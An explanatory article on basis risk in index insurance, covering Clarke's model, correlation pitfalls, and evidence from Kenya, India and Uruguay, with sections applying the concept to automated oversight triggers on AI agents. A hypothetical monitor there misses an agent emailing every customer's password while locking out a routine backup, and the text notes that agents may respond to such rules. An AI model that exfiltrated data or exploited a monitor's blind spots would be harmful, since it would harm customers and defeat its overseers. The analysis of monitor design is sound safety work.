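# Basis risk in automated AI actions: when the trigger is a measured index and not the harm itself

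## What is basis risk, and why does it arise when actions fire automatically?

Basis risk is the risk that an automatic payment or action does not match the loss or harm it is meant to address. Economists use the term mostly for index insurance (also called parametric insurance), which pays when a measurement such as rainfall or air pressure crosses a set level, whether or not the policyholder has lost anything. A similar mismatch can arise wherever a measurement is used as a proxy for harm and automatically triggers an action. Some of the thresholds and alarms that companies and governments use to oversee AI systems work this way.

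*A Theory of Rational Demand for Index Insurance* (Clarke, 2011) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical farmer whose policy pays out only when a specified weather station records bad weather. Pests or bad weather over her own fields destroy her entire crop, but the station records a good season, so the insurer owes her nothing. Although the contract has worked as written, she has lost the premium as well as the crop, which leaves her worse off than if she had never bought the policy.

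### From cotton futures to rainfall

The word "basis" comes from commodity trading. A merchant with a warehouse full of cotton loses money if the price falls before the cotton reaches a mill. The merchant can hedge against this by selling futures contracts, which are agreements to deliver cotton in a later month at a price fixed today. If the price drops, a gain on the contracts offsets the loss on the cotton, to the extent that the two prices move together. *Price Risks for Cotton and Cotton Products and Means of Reducing Them*, a 1955 US Department of Agriculture bulletin by Howell, defined the basis as the spread between the price of actual cotton of a given quality in a given market and the price of a given futures contract. An ordinary hedge does not protect against changes in that spread.

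Howell also measured how far cotton prices and the basis moved over eight-week periods in New Orleans, in the six years to July 1941 and the six years to July 1953. The price moved more than the basis 75 percent of the time, and on average 2.3 times as far. So a merchant who hedged usually, but not always, swapped a larger risk for a smaller one. Cotton futures usually gave weaker protection for yarn and cloth, because the price of a finished fabric depends on much besides raw cotton.

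The gap tends to be wider when the hedge is based on a different good from the one being hedged. The Institute for Financial Markets' *The cash-futures basis* gives the example of an airline that finds no futures contract for jet fuel and buys crude or heating oil contracts instead. The price of jet fuel may move closely with the price of the substitute for years and then diverge from it.

Index insurance takes this further, because the farmer hedges a harvest with a contract based on measured rainfall. In an explainer on how crop indices follow the farming year, the Global Inclusive Insurance Forum credits the first design to the Indian economist Chakravarti, who in 1920 envisaged a policy that would pay when a season's total rainfall fell below a threshold. The policies now on sale descend more directly from weather derivatives, which large corporations use to hedge against the weather,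 according to the World Bank chapter *Introduction to Weather Index Insurance* (2011). Clarke argues that these policies are derivatives, not insurance. International accounting standards distinguish the two in the same way, since only an insurance contract requires the policyholder to have suffered some adverse effect before any payment is due.

### Why insurers accept an index

Conventional insurance is *indemnity insurance*, which pays according to the policyholder's assessed loss. Assessing a loss on a small, remote farm is expensive, and even a visit may not establish the cause, since a poor harvest can come from drought or from poor farming. The insurer also risks adverse selection, in which the people most likely to claim are the most eager to buy, and moral hazard, in which insured farmers take less care of their crops.

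An index removes most of this work. The *index* is the quantity that somebody measures, here rainfall, and the *trigger* is the rule that starts an action when the index crosses a set level. The loss or harm that the action exists to compensate, limit or prevent is the *target outcome*. In 2008 the economist Skees, in *Innovations in Index Insurance for the Poor in Lower Income Countries*, worked through a simple drought contract with $50,000 of cover. Payment begins when the season's rainfall at the local station drops below 100 mm and reaches its maximum at 50 mm:

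payment = (100 − rainfall in mm) / (100 − 50) × $50,000

The farmer gets nothing at 110 mm, $20,000 at 80 mm, and the full $50,000 at 50 mm or less. The formula has no term for the state of her crop, so two farmers with the same contract receive the same sum even if one has lost the whole crop and the other has irrigated fields and a normal harvest.

Payment can also be quick. Business Daily's *Crop insurance via cell phone takes root in Kenya* describes Kilimo Salama, a scheme in which solar-powered weather stations transmit readings every 15 minutes. Each farmer's policy is tied to the nearest station, which is at most 20 kilometres away. If that station records too little rain early in the season or too much late in the season, every farmer in the area gets a payout without filing a claim.

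A further attraction is that farmers have little scope to influence the payout, because they cannot change how much rain falls. They may still be able to tamper with the gauges that measure it. The U.S. Department of Justice announced that two Colorado farmers had agreed to pay over $6.5 million to resolve allegations that they tampered with and damaged rain gauges in 2016 and 2017, so that the gauges would record less rain than fell and federal crop insurance would pay. The World Bank chapter therefore overstates the case when it says that farmers have neither the ability nor the incentive to influence a claim, and the chapter itself recommends automatic stations that are secure against tampering.

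The *premium multiple* is the price of cover divided by its expected payout. A policy that costs $150 a year and pays out $100 a year on average has a multiple of 1.5. Lower running costs should, other things equal, reduce the multiple. Governments and insurers can use the same mechanism as farmers through *catastrophe bonds*, whose investors lose principal to the insured party when a disaster meets a defined trigger. If that trigger is a storm's air pressure or an earthquake's magnitude, the government or insurer bears basis risk just as the farmer does.

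Indemnity insurance has basis risk too, as insurers sometimes point out. A 2025 article in Insurance Journal cites deductibles, exclusions and bad claims handling, any of which can leave a policyholder with less than the loss. It would therefore be unfair to compare index insurance with a perfect policy that nobody sells. Still, an adjuster who visits a ruined field will at least see that it is ruined, while under an index policy nobody looks. Skipping the inspection saves money but also introduces the error, which is why basis risk accompanies automatic action so regularly. If a low rainfall reading only sent an adjuster to the farm, a false alarm would lead to a wasted trip instead of a mistaken payout.

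### Two ways to match and two ways to fail

*Basis risk* is the risk that the trigger's action does not match the target outcome. If the trigger either fires or does not, and the outcome either occurs or does not, there are four combinations.

| | The crop fails | The crop survives |
|---|---|---|
| **The policy pays** | Match | Needless firing |
| **The policy does not pay** | Miss | Match |

A *miss*, which insurance writers also call downside basis risk, occurs when the target outcome happens but the trigger does not fire, as with Clarke's farmer. A *needless firing*, or upside basis risk, occurs when the trigger fires without the target outcome. In real contracts, a payment can also arrive but be too small, which the table does not show. Clarke assigns a probability to each of the table's four cells, which makes it possible to work out when a policy is worth buying.

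Payouts without a loss and losses without a payout can offset each other across an insurer's portfolio, but that does not help a farmer who holds one contract and is not paid when she loses her maize. Gao, Yang and Liu (2024), in *Managing Basis Risks in Weather Parametric Insurance*, simulated 100 contracts over 1,000 years of random disasters, scoring the first kind of error as +1 and the second as −1. The yearly average ranged from about −0.2 to +0.2 of the premium on single contracts, but was only 0.005 across the whole portfolio.

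### Where the mismatch comes from

Distance is the most obvious source of basis risk. Virginia Tech's *New research shows how farmers can be left dry by rainfall insurance* (2025) describes the US government's rainfall policy for pasture, which pays according to the average rainfall in a grid square 17 miles on each side. Rain over one part of the square can raise the average enough that a farm suffering drought in another part gets no payment, as the article illustrates. Miguel Robles of the International Food Policy Research Institute told National Geographic that the Kenyan scheme has the same problem, because farmers care about the weather at their plots and the station is somewhere else.

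Basis risk can also come from timing, because the period of cover may not match the crop's growing season. For example, if the rains come late and the farmer sows late, a drought may arrive after the policy has expired.

Basis risk can also come from the design of the index, meaning the choice of what to measure and how to turn it into a payment. Robles gave the example of a policy that considers only monthly rainfall. A deluge can wreck a crop in one day even if the month's total rainfall is ordinary.

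Finally, some losses affect only one policyholder, as when insects damage one field but not the next. *Basis Risk and the Welfare Gains from Index Insurance* (Jensen, Barrett and Mude, 2014), a study of livestock insurance in northern Kenya, separates these losses from design faults by making two comparisons. It first compares the index with the average loss in a district, and any difference is design risk. It then compares each household's loss with the district average. Even an index that tracked the district average perfectly would leave this second difference unchanged.

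These categories overlap, and authors divide them differently. Hail damage to a single farm, for example, depends on location and is also specific to one policyholder. An index suits harms that affect a wide area similarly, so the World Bank chapter recommends index cover for drought and advises against it for hail and fire.

### The same parts in an automated action on an AI system

Insurance economists developed these terms for prices, rain and livestock. Applying them to AI is an analogy, and an invented example shows how closely the parts match.

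Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own with software tools, to look after a customer database. A monitoring program gives the agent a risk score from 0 to 100, which rises with the number of records the agent reads per minute and the number of times the database refuses it access. When the score passes 80, the program immediately cuts off the agent's access without needing an employee's approval. The score is the index, the rule about 80 is the trigger, and cutting off access is the action. The target outcome is the theft or destruction of customer data. The rule is an *oversight trigger*, a threshold or alarm that starts a restriction, review, pause or report concerning an AI system or its user.

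All four combinations can occur. If the agent starts rapidly copying the database to an outside address, the program stops it. If it spends the day on routine corrections with a score of 10, nothing happens. If it attaches a small file containing every customer's password to an email it has permission to send, the score stays at 12, which is a miss. If it runs the monthly backup and reads every record in the database, as it should, the score reaches 95. The program then locks the agent out, which is a needless firing, and the backup fails.

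The sources of mismatch in insurance also apply to automated AI actions. The monitor may watch one server while the agent does damage on another (place). The program may compute the score once an hour when a deletion takes four seconds (timing), or count reads and refusals instead of measuring the data that leaves the company (design). A limit that suits most customers may be far too lax for one whose home address must stay secret from a violent relative (a loss specific to one person). It is harder to say whether the insurance evidence also applies, partly because an agent, unlike rainfall, may respond to the rule.

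### A bad reading, or a good reading of the wrong thing

A trigger can fail because the measurement is wrong. In Colorado, rain fell but damaged gauges did not record it. In the Virginia Tech study, switching from one rainfall dataset to another changed simulated payouts by as much as 40 percent. Measurement error is part of the reason, since both datasets are meant to describe the same rain and at least one must be wrong.

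A trigger can also fail when the measurement is perfectly accurate. A season's total rainfall may be healthy and correctly recorded even though a short dry spell at the wrong stage of growth ruined the crop. A better gauge would not have helped, because the total was the wrong thing to measure. Similarly, the station 20 kilometres away may record its own rainfall perfectly, and the error is in treating that reading as the rainfall on the farm. Jensen and colleagues note that most index policies are even further removed from the harm, because insurance is ultimately meant to protect a family's standard of living, and neither rainfall nor maize yield measures that.

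We can tell the two failures apart by asking whether the trigger would have worked if the reading had been correct. If the database agent's activity log had dropped half of its entries, a complete log might have raised the score above 80 in time. In the case of the emailed passwords, a complete log would not have changed the score, because the agent read few records and had no requests refused, and the program correctly computed a score of 12.

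The test is harder to apply to a risk score than to rain. An inspector can check one rain gauge against another because a millimetre of rain is the same amount whoever measures it. A score of 80 often has no meaning outside the formula that produced it, unless its designers have tied it to something an outsider could count, such as the share of sessions at that score that end in data loss. Without such a tie, it is still unclear whether 80 is dangerous, even if the program has no bugs and every input is correct.

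## How is the mismatch measured, and when does it make protection worse than none?

Whether an index policy is worth buying depends on how often its payouts fail to match the farmer's losses, what it costs and how much she fears her worst years. Clarke combined these in a small model, which gives a precise limit beyond which the policy leaves her worse off than having no cover. The model also helps judge economists' many measures of basis risk, some of which can rank a harmful policy above a useful one.

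### Four outcomes and a premium

The buyer in Clarke's model starts with wealth w and loses L with probability p. The trigger fires with probability q, and r is the probability that a year brings a loss but no payment (a miss). The share of losses that go unpaid is r/p, which is larger than r. Together, p, q and r determine the probabilities of all four combinations of loss and payment. Clarke assumes that r is above zero and that a payment is more likely in a year with a loss than in a year without one.

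The buyer chooses α, the share of the possible loss that she wants to cover. Each firing then pays her αL, so the policy pays out qαL a year on average. The insurer multiplies this by the premium multiple m:

premium = q × m × α × L

A farmer has wealth of 150 and may lose 100. Losses and payments each come one year in three (p = q = 1/3), and one year in nine brings a loss without a payment (r = 1/9). She insures half of the loss (α = 0.5) at a premium of 1.5 times the expected payment. The premium is therefore 1/3 × 1.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 25, and she receives 50 each time the index triggers.

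| Outcome | Probability | In the example | Wealth without cover | Wealth with cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, no payment (miss) | r | 1/9 | 50 | 25 |
| Loss, payment | p − r | 2/9 | 50 | 75 |
| No loss, no payment | 1 − q − r | 5/9 | 150 | 125 |
| No loss, payment (needless firing) | q + r − p | 1/9 | 150 | 175 |

Without cover, her wealth is either 50 or 150. With cover, it ranges from 25 to 175. Her average wealth falls from about 117 to about 108 because the premium exceeds the average payout. In return, she has 75 instead of 50 in the bad year shown in the second row.

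### Why the most cautious buyer wants no cover

In economics, an infinitely risk-averse person cares only about making the worst possible outcome as good as possible. In the example, the policy lowers the worst outcome from 50 to 25, so this person refuses it. A smaller policy would not help, because her worst outcome would still be a loss without a payment, which leaves her with w − L minus the premium. However small the premium, that is less than the w − L she would have without cover.

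Ordinary indemnity insurance, by contrast, pays after every loss, so the same person would insure the whole amount as long as the premium was smaller than the loss. Clarke proves that with basis risk, the best amount of cover shrinks to zero as risk aversion grows without limit.

People who are indifferent to risk also refuse if the multiple is above 1, because cover lowers their average wealth. For the two families of utility function that economists use most, Clarke shows that as risk aversion increases, demand for such cover either stays at zero or rises and then falls. Field researchers in India had found that the most risk-averse farmers were especially unlikely to buy rainfall policies. Other economists had attributed this to distrust of the product or a shortage of cash, but under Clarke's model these farmers may have been making a good decision.

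The mathematics is the same whether a policy fails to cover a loss because the insurer went bankrupt, because it refused a valid claim, or because a weather station recorded the wrong rainfall. But if the only risk is a 1 percent chance that the insurer goes bankrupt, the policy can still be worth buying at almost any price below its payout.

### The price at which cover stops being worth buying

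Clarke's central result for our purposes is that no risk-averse person should buy any cover if

r ≥ p(1 − qm)

The policy pays in a share (p − r)/p of the years in which the farmer suffers a loss, so her average payment in those years is αL × (p − r)/p. She pays the premium of qmαL every year. If the premium is at least as large as that average payment, insurance leaves her no richer on average in loss years, and it makes her income in those years less predictable because she gets the payment only in some of them. She is also poorer on average in good years, because payments are rarer then and she still owes the premium. A risk-averse person dislikes both changes. Cancelling αL from qmαL ≥ αL × (p − r)/p and rearranging gives Clarke's condition.

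In the example, the policy pays in two of every three loss years, so the average payment in a loss year is 33.33, against a premium of 25. The policy therefore leaves the buyer 8.33 better off, on average, in a loss year. If the multiple rises from 1.5 to 2, the premium rises to 33.33 and the gain disappears. At a multiple of 2 or more, the policy is worthless to every risk-averse buyer.

We can also express this condition as a ratio, the chance of a payment in a loss year (here 2/3) divided by the chance of a payment in any year (1/3). The result, 2, is the multiple at which cover stops being worth buying. A trigger that fires only slightly more often in loss years than in all years has a ratio close to 1, so the cover is useful only if it is sold almost at cost.

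Even when the multiple is below the limit, too much cover can leave the farmer worse off than none. Suppose her coefficient of relative risk aversion is 2, a value that Clarke uses in one illustration. Without cover, her prospects are worth as much to her as a certain wealth of 90. The policy in the table, which covers half of the loss at a multiple of 1.5, reduces that to 80. She would do best to cover about 9 percent of the loss. Clarke also derives an upper bound on the best amount of cover for anyone whose aversion to risk falls as wealth rises, meaning that she would accept any gamble when rich that she would accept when poor. In the example, the bound is about 17 percent of the loss. Even at a multiple of 1, where the insurer takes nothing for its costs, it is 75 percent.

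A person can be harmed by buying too much of a policy that is worth having in a small amount. Harrison, Morsink and Schneider found in 2020 that buying too much is an important cause of welfare losses from index insurance, and that people who understood insurance better made better decisions about it.

Clarke notes that a government could report a large success from subsidising one of these policies even if its customers would be right to refuse it and would gladly take the subsidy in cash instead. Suppose the poverty line is at 60. Without cover, the farmer falls below it in one year out of three. With cover, she falls below it only after a miss, one year in nine, so the expected number of poor people drops by two thirds. But when she is poor she now has 25 instead of 50, and a count of people below the line doesn't measure how far below it they are.

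### Maize policies and the limit of 1.75

Clarke applied the test to maize policies on sale in 2009 in 31 neighbouring subdistricts of a developing country, unnamed in the paper for confidentiality. For each year from 1999 to 2007, Clarke paired each subdistrict's average yield with the payment its policy would have made. Eighteen records were missing, which left 261 pairs. Nine years of records are too few to judge a single policy, so Clarke pooled the pairs from all the policies, expressing each payment as a share of the largest that the policy would have made in the period, and then sorted the pairs by yield into 20 groups.

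The worst group held 13 pairs, with an average yield of 831 kilograms per hectare, against 5,381 in the best group. In five of the 13, the policy would have paid nothing. The average payment in the worst group was 52.0 percent of the maximum, 1.75 times the average of 29.7 percent across all 261 pairs. If the premium were more than 1.75 times that overall average, it would exceed the average payment even in the worst years, and no risk-averse farmer should buy the policy.

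Even below the limit, farmers with constant relative risk aversion should have covered at most 9.6 percent of the possible loss at a multiple of 1, 2.7 percent at 1.25 and 0.9 percent at 1.5.

Other economists had estimated the multiples of seven unsubsidised rainfall policies in India at 1.75 to 5.26. If those policies tracked harvests no better than the maize policies did, the low sales are what we should expect from well-informed farmers. That is a large assumption, because the prices come from one set of policies and the yields from another. The figure of 52.0 percent also rests on only 13 records. On the other hand, Clarke used average yields for whole subdistricts. A single farm can lose its crop in a year when its subdistrict does well, so the match for an individual farmer was probably worse.

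Lichtenberg and Iglesias Martínez (2022), in *Index Insurance and Basis Risk*, argue that cost, rather than basis risk, is the main obstacle to farmers buying index insurance, and that insurers offer too much protection at too high a price. They modelled farmers who could choose both the amount of cover and the index level at which payment begins. In their simulations, farmers chose a much lower trigger than the standard one, so the policy paid only after very bad weather. The farmers accepted more misses in exchange for a lower premium and larger payments in a catastrophe, and they were more likely to buy. The result is theoretical, and the economists call for field trials.

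It fits Clarke's condition better than it might seem to. Suppose we make the trigger in our example stricter, so that it fires one year in five instead of one in three and catches half of the losses instead of two thirds. It now misses more losses, but a payment is 2.5 times as likely in a loss year as in any year (1/2 divided by 1/5), so cover is worth considering up to a multiple of 2.5 instead of 2. Price and misses appear in the same inequality, so which of them to blame for poor sales is partly a matter of taste.

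Some evidence from India suggests that index insurance works best for severe losses. ICPP's *Re-designing crop insurance*, a policy brief based on work by Negi and Ramaswami, compares the ratio of expected claims to premium for several designs. The ratio rises steeply above 1 for a policy that covers only yields more than one standard deviation below the mean, because rainfall and yield are more closely related in extreme years. The brief finds lower basis risk in this catastrophe-only policy, whereas Lichtenberg and Iglesias Martínez find higher, probably because they count misses differently. A moderate loss without a payment is a miss if the policy is supposed to cover all losses, but not if it is supposed to cover only disasters.

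### Deciding which losses count

Measuring basis risk therefore requires choosing a target outcome. Morsink, Clarke and Mapfumo (2016), in *How to Measure Whether Index Insurance Provides Reliable Protection*, illustrate this with Angela, a maize farmer in northern Ghana who buys a policy against too little rain. Because she has the policy, she borrows money for better seed and fertiliser. Locusts damage the maize early in the season and floods destroy what is left. The policy correctly pays nothing under its terms, and Angela still owes the loan.

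There was no miss if the target outcome is crop loss from drought, but the miss could hardly have been worse if the target is crop loss from any cause. Morsink and colleagues call a mismatch with losses from the peril the policy covers "insured peril basis risk" and a mismatch with total crop losses "production smoothing basis risk". Insurers prefer to be judged on the peril named in the contract, but a donor who funds the scheme to reduce poverty needs to know how well payouts match total crop losses. Morsink and colleagues write that selling a good drought policy where floods do most of the damage would be irresponsible.

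### A high correlation can hide the worst miss

The most familiar measure is the correlation between losses and the index, or between losses and payouts. It runs from −1 to 1, and a value near 1 means the two rise and fall together. This measure can mislead badly, as an invented example shows. A household has wealth of 110. Over twenty seasons, it suffered nine droughts that cost it 50 each and one flood that cost it 80. It can choose between a policy based on a rain gauge, which pays 50 in every drought, and a policy based on satellite images of the crop, which makes more mistakes but detects the flood.

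| Seasons | Loss | Gauge policy pays | Satellite policy pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 good seasons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 good seasons | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 6 droughts | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 droughts | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 1 flood | 80 | 0 | 50 |

Each policy pays out nine times, for a total of 450, and costs 22.50 a season at a multiple of 1. Which policy is better still depends on which of the usual measures is used.

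| Measure | Gauge policy | Satellite policy |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of loss and payout | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Losses missed | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Mean squared difference between loss and payout | 320 | 670 |
| Miss rate in the flood | 100% | 0% |
| Average payout in the flood ÷ premium | 0 | 2.2 |
| Lowest wealth (30 without cover) | 7.50 | 37.50 |

The gauge policy scores better than the satellite policy on the first three measures and worse on the last three. For a household whose coefficient of relative risk aversion is 2, the last three rank the policies correctly. The household would value its prospects as highly as a certain 73 with no policy, 74 with the satellite policy and 57 with the gauge policy. The gauge policy is worse than no policy despite its higher correlation, because its single miss comes in the season when the household can least afford to have paid a premium.

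Correlation misleads here because it ignores how poor the household is when an error occurs. Morsink and colleagues add that it weights needless firings and misses equally, although misses matter far more to poor farmers. In *A Better Trigger*, Teh and Woolnough looked for a ranking of indices that every risk-averse person would accept, and also found that a higher correlation does not necessarily mean a better index.

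A weak correlation is still a warning sign. The policies in Clarke's maize data turned out to be poor, and the average correlation between yield and payment was only −0.16, when it should be strongly negative because payments should rise as yields fall.

### Measuring what happens in the worst years

Morsink and colleagues propose two indicators that cover only severe losses. As an example, they define a severe loss as more than 70 percent of the average harvest, but stress that the cutoff is a policy decision. One could instead set it at the point where families start to sell their animals or take their children out of school.

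The *probability of catastrophic basis risk* is the miss rate given a severe loss. It was calculated for 270 rainfall policies in one Indian state, using nine years of records for each. Severe losses occurred in 148 of the 2,430 policy-years. In 75 of those 148, the policy would have paid nothing or less than the premium, a miss rate of 51 percent. Fitting a curve to the data and counting any payment, however small, gave a rate of 33 percent. Both figures describe the same policies, so a reported miss rate means little until we know how large a payment has to be to count.

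The same counts allow a rough version of Clarke's test. The policies made a significant payment in 49 percent of the bad years and in 36 percent of all years, so payments were about 1.4 times as common in bad years as overall. If every payment had been the same size, cover would not have been worth buying above a multiple of about 1.4.

The second indicator takes the size of payments and the price into account. The *catastrophic performance ratio* is

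average payment in years of severe loss / premium

For the farmer in Clarke's model, the ratio is 33.33 / 25 = 1.33. It falls to exactly 1 when the multiple reaches 2, because a ratio of 1 or less, whatever the size of the loss, is equivalent to Clarke's no-purchase condition. The 2016 published version of Clarke's paper includes a simple ratio for monitoring basis risk.

For the 270 Indian policies the ratio was 1.01, so a farmer who had lost most of her crop could expect a payout 1% larger than her premium. This is an upper bound, because the yields were again averages for whole subdistricts.

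Insurers more often publish the claims ratio, which is the share of all premiums that they pay back in claims. Morsink and colleagues show why it cannot replace the performance ratio. An insurer that returns 80 cents of every premium dollar may pay farmers $1.10 per dollar in catastrophic years or $6, depending on when it makes the payments. They regard the first as poor value and the second as reliable cover. (A footnote in the same paper treats 1 as the score of a contract that fully covers catastrophic losses, which is hard to square with this. The definition supports the higher standard.)

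The performance ratio is an average, so it doesn't show how often a policy fails to pay. A policy that pays 12 times the premium in half of all disasters and nothing in the other half scores 6, the same as one that pays 6 times the premium every time. A cautious buyer would much prefer the second policy, so we need the miss rate as well as the ratio. BASIS's *Measuring Index Insurance Quality* (2017) calculates both the chance of payment and the payout per dollar of premium at each level of loss, then weights the results by how likely each yield is.

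All this requires data that few insurers collect. Measuring the miss rate of a policy that pays once in ten years would take decades, and by then farming would have changed. Morsink and colleagues therefore recommend pooling many similar policies, as they did in India, and, where nobody recorded yields, asking farmers which past years were good or bad. In our twenty-season example, the decisive figures rest on one flood, which is too little evidence to rely on. Columbia SIPA (2026) nevertheless recommends making performance in bad years a basic screening question before deploying a scheme, to catch the problem before the scheme grows.

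### Keeping the whole distribution, or weighting the errors

Any single number leaves something out, so another approach is to look at every difference between loss and payout. Louaas and Picard (2022), in *On the design of optimal parametric insurance*, define basis risk slightly differently, as the actual loss minus the best estimate of the loss that the index allows. This separates two problems that the plain difference combines. A payout below the best estimate shows that the policy's formula pays too little. If the best estimate is itself far from the actual loss, the index carries too little information and no formula can correct that. They prove that more detailed information reduces this kind of basis risk, though the extra detail may cost more than it is worth.

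Assa (2026), in *NatPar*, recommends reporting the distribution the way insurers already report catastrophe losses. One curve would show how often the shortfall exceeds any given amount, and another would do the same for overpayment. In our example, the shortfall curve shows that the gauge policy's payout falls more than 50 short of the loss in 5 percent of seasons, while the satellite policy's payout never falls that far short.

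Assa also modeled frost insurance in three simulated regions, setting the average payout equal to the average loss. Because payouts were capped and losses were not, policyholders tended to receive more than they lost over short and moderate periods, but payouts fell short in disasters that occur once in several decades or less often. A reviewer who looked only at averages would have found no mismatch. Assa presents this pattern as a hypothesis for others to test.

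Designers who want a computer to search for the best policy need a single number to minimise. The usual choice is the mean squared difference between payment and loss, which gives large errors more weight than small ones but counts a payment that is 50 too high the same as one that is 50 too low. Maier and Scherer (2025), in *Expectiles as basis risk-optimal payment schemes in parametric insurance*, instead weight squared shortfalls by γ and squared overpayments by 1 − γ. The two count equally at γ = 0.5, while at γ = 0.8 a shortfall counts four times as much as an overpayment of the same size. They use the measure to derive payment schemes, but it can also score an existing policy.

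The weighting improves the measure by accounting for the direction of the error, but it still favors the wrong policy for the household in our example. The gauge policy's one shortfall of 80 adds 6,400 to the sum of squares. The satellite policy's three shortfalls of 50 and one of 30 add 8,400, and it also has overpayments, so the gauge policy scores better at every value of γ. Squaring gives an error of 80 more weight than an error of 50, but not enough to reflect how much it matters to a family left with almost nothing. For a buyer close to ruin, we have to look at the wealth she ends up with, as Clarke's model does.

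### A safeguard with a running cost

Maier and Scherer's survey of earlier measures includes one that assigns a cost to each of the four combinations of loss and payment, weights each cost by the combination's probability, and adds the results. This method can be used without an insurance contract, and it suggests how Clarke's condition might apply to an automated safeguard. Clarke wrote only about financial contracts, so the rest of this argument is an inference from the model and uses invented numbers.

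Consider again the program that cuts off an AI agent's access to a customer database. Let p now be the probability of a data theft in a given month and r the probability of a theft that the program misses. The program costs c a month to run, whether or not anything happens, and a correct firing prevents damage worth s. In months with a theft, the program prevents s × (1 − r/p) on average. A risk-averse company is better off without it if

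c ≥ s(1 − r/p), or equivalently r ≥ p(1 − c/s)

The second form is Clarke's condition with c/s in place of qm. By the same reasoning as before, if the condition holds, the program makes the bad months no better on average and less predictable, and it makes the quiet months worse by at least its running cost. The safeguard has a further disadvantage because a farmer can spend a needless payment, while a company whose safeguard fires needlessly gets only an interrupted backup.

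The condition will rarely hold for a cheap monitor. Suppose the program costs $2,000 a month, prevents $80,000 of damage when it fires in time, and misses 60 percent of thefts. It still prevents $32,000 of damage on average in a month with a theft, far more than it costs. A high miss rate alone is therefore not enough to make a cheap safeguard worse than none. The program may still not be worthwhile, since thefts may be very rare and it may often fire needlessly. A later section works through that arithmetic.

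Relying on a safeguard can make it worse than having none. Angela took out her loan because she had insurance, and the loan made the miss far more expensive. Staff may likewise watch the agent less closely because they trust the program. Suppose this makes each missed theft $30,000 more damaging and saves nothing elsewhere. At a miss rate of 60 percent, the program still improves the average month with a theft by $12,000 ($32,000 of damage prevented, less $2,000 in running costs and $18,000 in extra damage). At a miss rate of 80 percent, it prevents only $16,000 of damage, while the extra damage rises to $24,000. After running costs, the company is on average $10,000 worse off in the months the program was bought to protect.

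## How often do index-insurance payouts miss real losses?

Measuring how often an index policy misses real losses requires a record of what its policyholders lost. Researchers recorded the losses of livestock herders in northern Kenya for four years, in the first detailed check of an index against household losses in a developing country.

### Eight seasons of herd losses in Kenya

Index-Based Livestock Insurance went on sale in Kenya's Marsabit district in January 2010. Satellites measure how green the vegetation is, which indicates how much the animals have to eat. The designers fitted a formula to past records of livestock deaths, so that it converts the greenness readings into a predicted death rate for each administrative division. The policy pays when that rate exceeds 15 percent:

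payment = (predicted death rate − 15%) × insured value of the herd

If the formula predicts that 40 percent of animals will die, every policyholder in the division receives 25 percent of the insured value, whatever happened to her own herd.

The index and the loss are both death rates, so they are easy to compare. Jensen and colleagues used yearly interviews from 2009 to 2012 to work out each household's losses in eight half-yearly seasons. They calculated what full insurance would have paid, including in the three seasons before the policy went on sale. They kept only the 736 households that took part in every round and always had at least one animal. This probably understates losses, because a family that lost its whole herd dropped out of the sample.

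Four divisions and eight seasons give 32 comparisons between the index and the average loss in a division. In four, average losses exceeded 15 percent but the index did not (a miss). In eight, the index exceeded 15 percent but average losses did not (a needless firing). The trigger was wrong in 12 of the 32 cases, although the index's designers had built it to minimise basis risk.

The worst outcome in Clarke's model also appeared in the data, but in only 16 of 5,888 household-seasons. In each, a family lost almost every animal, and the commercial premium would have exceeded the combined value of the payout and the surviving animals.

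### Shared losses and individual losses

*Index insurance quality and basis risk* (Jensen, Barrett and Mude, 2016), the published version of the study, reports that the insurance removed an average of 63 percent of the risk from large shared losses. Policyholders still carried an average of 69 percent of their original risk from all large losses, including those that were not shared.

Even a perfect index covers only the shared part of a loss. Suppose a division loses 20 percent of its animals in a drought and one herder loses 50 percent. Of her loss, 20 points are shared and 30 are individual. A perfect index would predict 20 percent, and the policy would pay her 5 percent of her herd's value.

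The Kenyan study measures risk by squaring the amount by which losses exceed 15 percent, so severe seasons count heavily. By this measure, large shared losses made up only about 20 percent of the average household's risk. Removing 63 percent of that share would cut total risk by roughly 13 percent, leaving 87 percent rather than 69.

Most of the remaining reduction came from payouts that the division's average losses did not justify. In some seasons the index crossed 15 percent although average losses were lower. Some households that received these payouts had lost many animals, so a payment that was unwarranted for the division as a whole still matched their own losses.

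Drought caused 47 percent of the livestock deaths in the survey, but losses varied widely between households even during droughts, and neither herd size, income nor location explained much of the variation. The proportion of total risk that herders in a locality shared also differed from place to place. It was less than 15 percent in five of the 16 localities, where even a perfect local index would have left most of the risk uncovered, and more than 40 percent in four others.

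These percentages leave out the premium. Jensen, Barrett and Mude (2015), in *Index-based insurance*, a short brief on the same data, simulated whether households would be better off after paying it. At the commercial price, 56 percent gained in one pricing region and about 60 percent in the other. At the subsidised price, more than 90 percent gained in both. But that price was below the average payout, so a household could gain even if the index tracked its losses badly.

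In the working paper, however, households that lost more than 15 percent of their herds in a season did worse on average with commercially priced cover than without it. Their premiums exceeded their payouts, so the performance ratio was below 1. A majority of households can still gain, because the policy suits some much better than others and because the simulation gives more weight to the worst seasons than a simple average does.

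### Failed harvests in India, Uruguay and Zambia

The Indian evidence comes from a much larger program, the government's Weather Based Crop Insurance Scheme. More than nine million farmers held its policies in 2010–11, most of them because they had borrowed from a bank and so had to buy one. In *Weather Based Crop Insurance in India*, Clarke, Mahul and colleagues (2012) calculated what 270 of these policies would have paid from 1999 to 2007. The miss rates of 33 and 51 percent in the previous section appear to come from the same records.

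In their analysis, when an area's harvest failed completely, the average payment was only 12 percent of the sum insured, so many of the farmers who counted as paid would have received little. When the harvest was twice its normal size, the chance of a payment was still 45 percent and the average payment was 6 percent of the sum insured. Farmers were therefore spending much of their premium on payouts in good years. For some crops, payments were lower when yields were lower.

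The yield records may exaggerate the misses. Officials estimated yields by cutting sample plots, and an older insurance scheme used the same estimates to decide claims. Some officials may have reported low yields to trigger payments, in which case some of the recorded crop failures never happened. Clarke and colleagues found little sign of overstated yields, so errors in the records are less likely to explain the payouts in good years.

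Ceballos (2017), in *Demand and Design Considerations for Smallholder Farmers' Weather Index Insurance Products*, isolated the misses caused by distance between the farm and the weather gauge by simulating a policy against excess rain in Uruguay. The simulation used records from the national weather stations and a dense local network of 34 more. A miss occurred when enough rain fell on the farm to justify a payment but not on the gauge named in the contract. Depending on the farm's location, the policy failed to pay for one to five of every ten critical losses. Misses became more common with distance, but the increase slowed farther out, and farmers tended to overestimate the increase.

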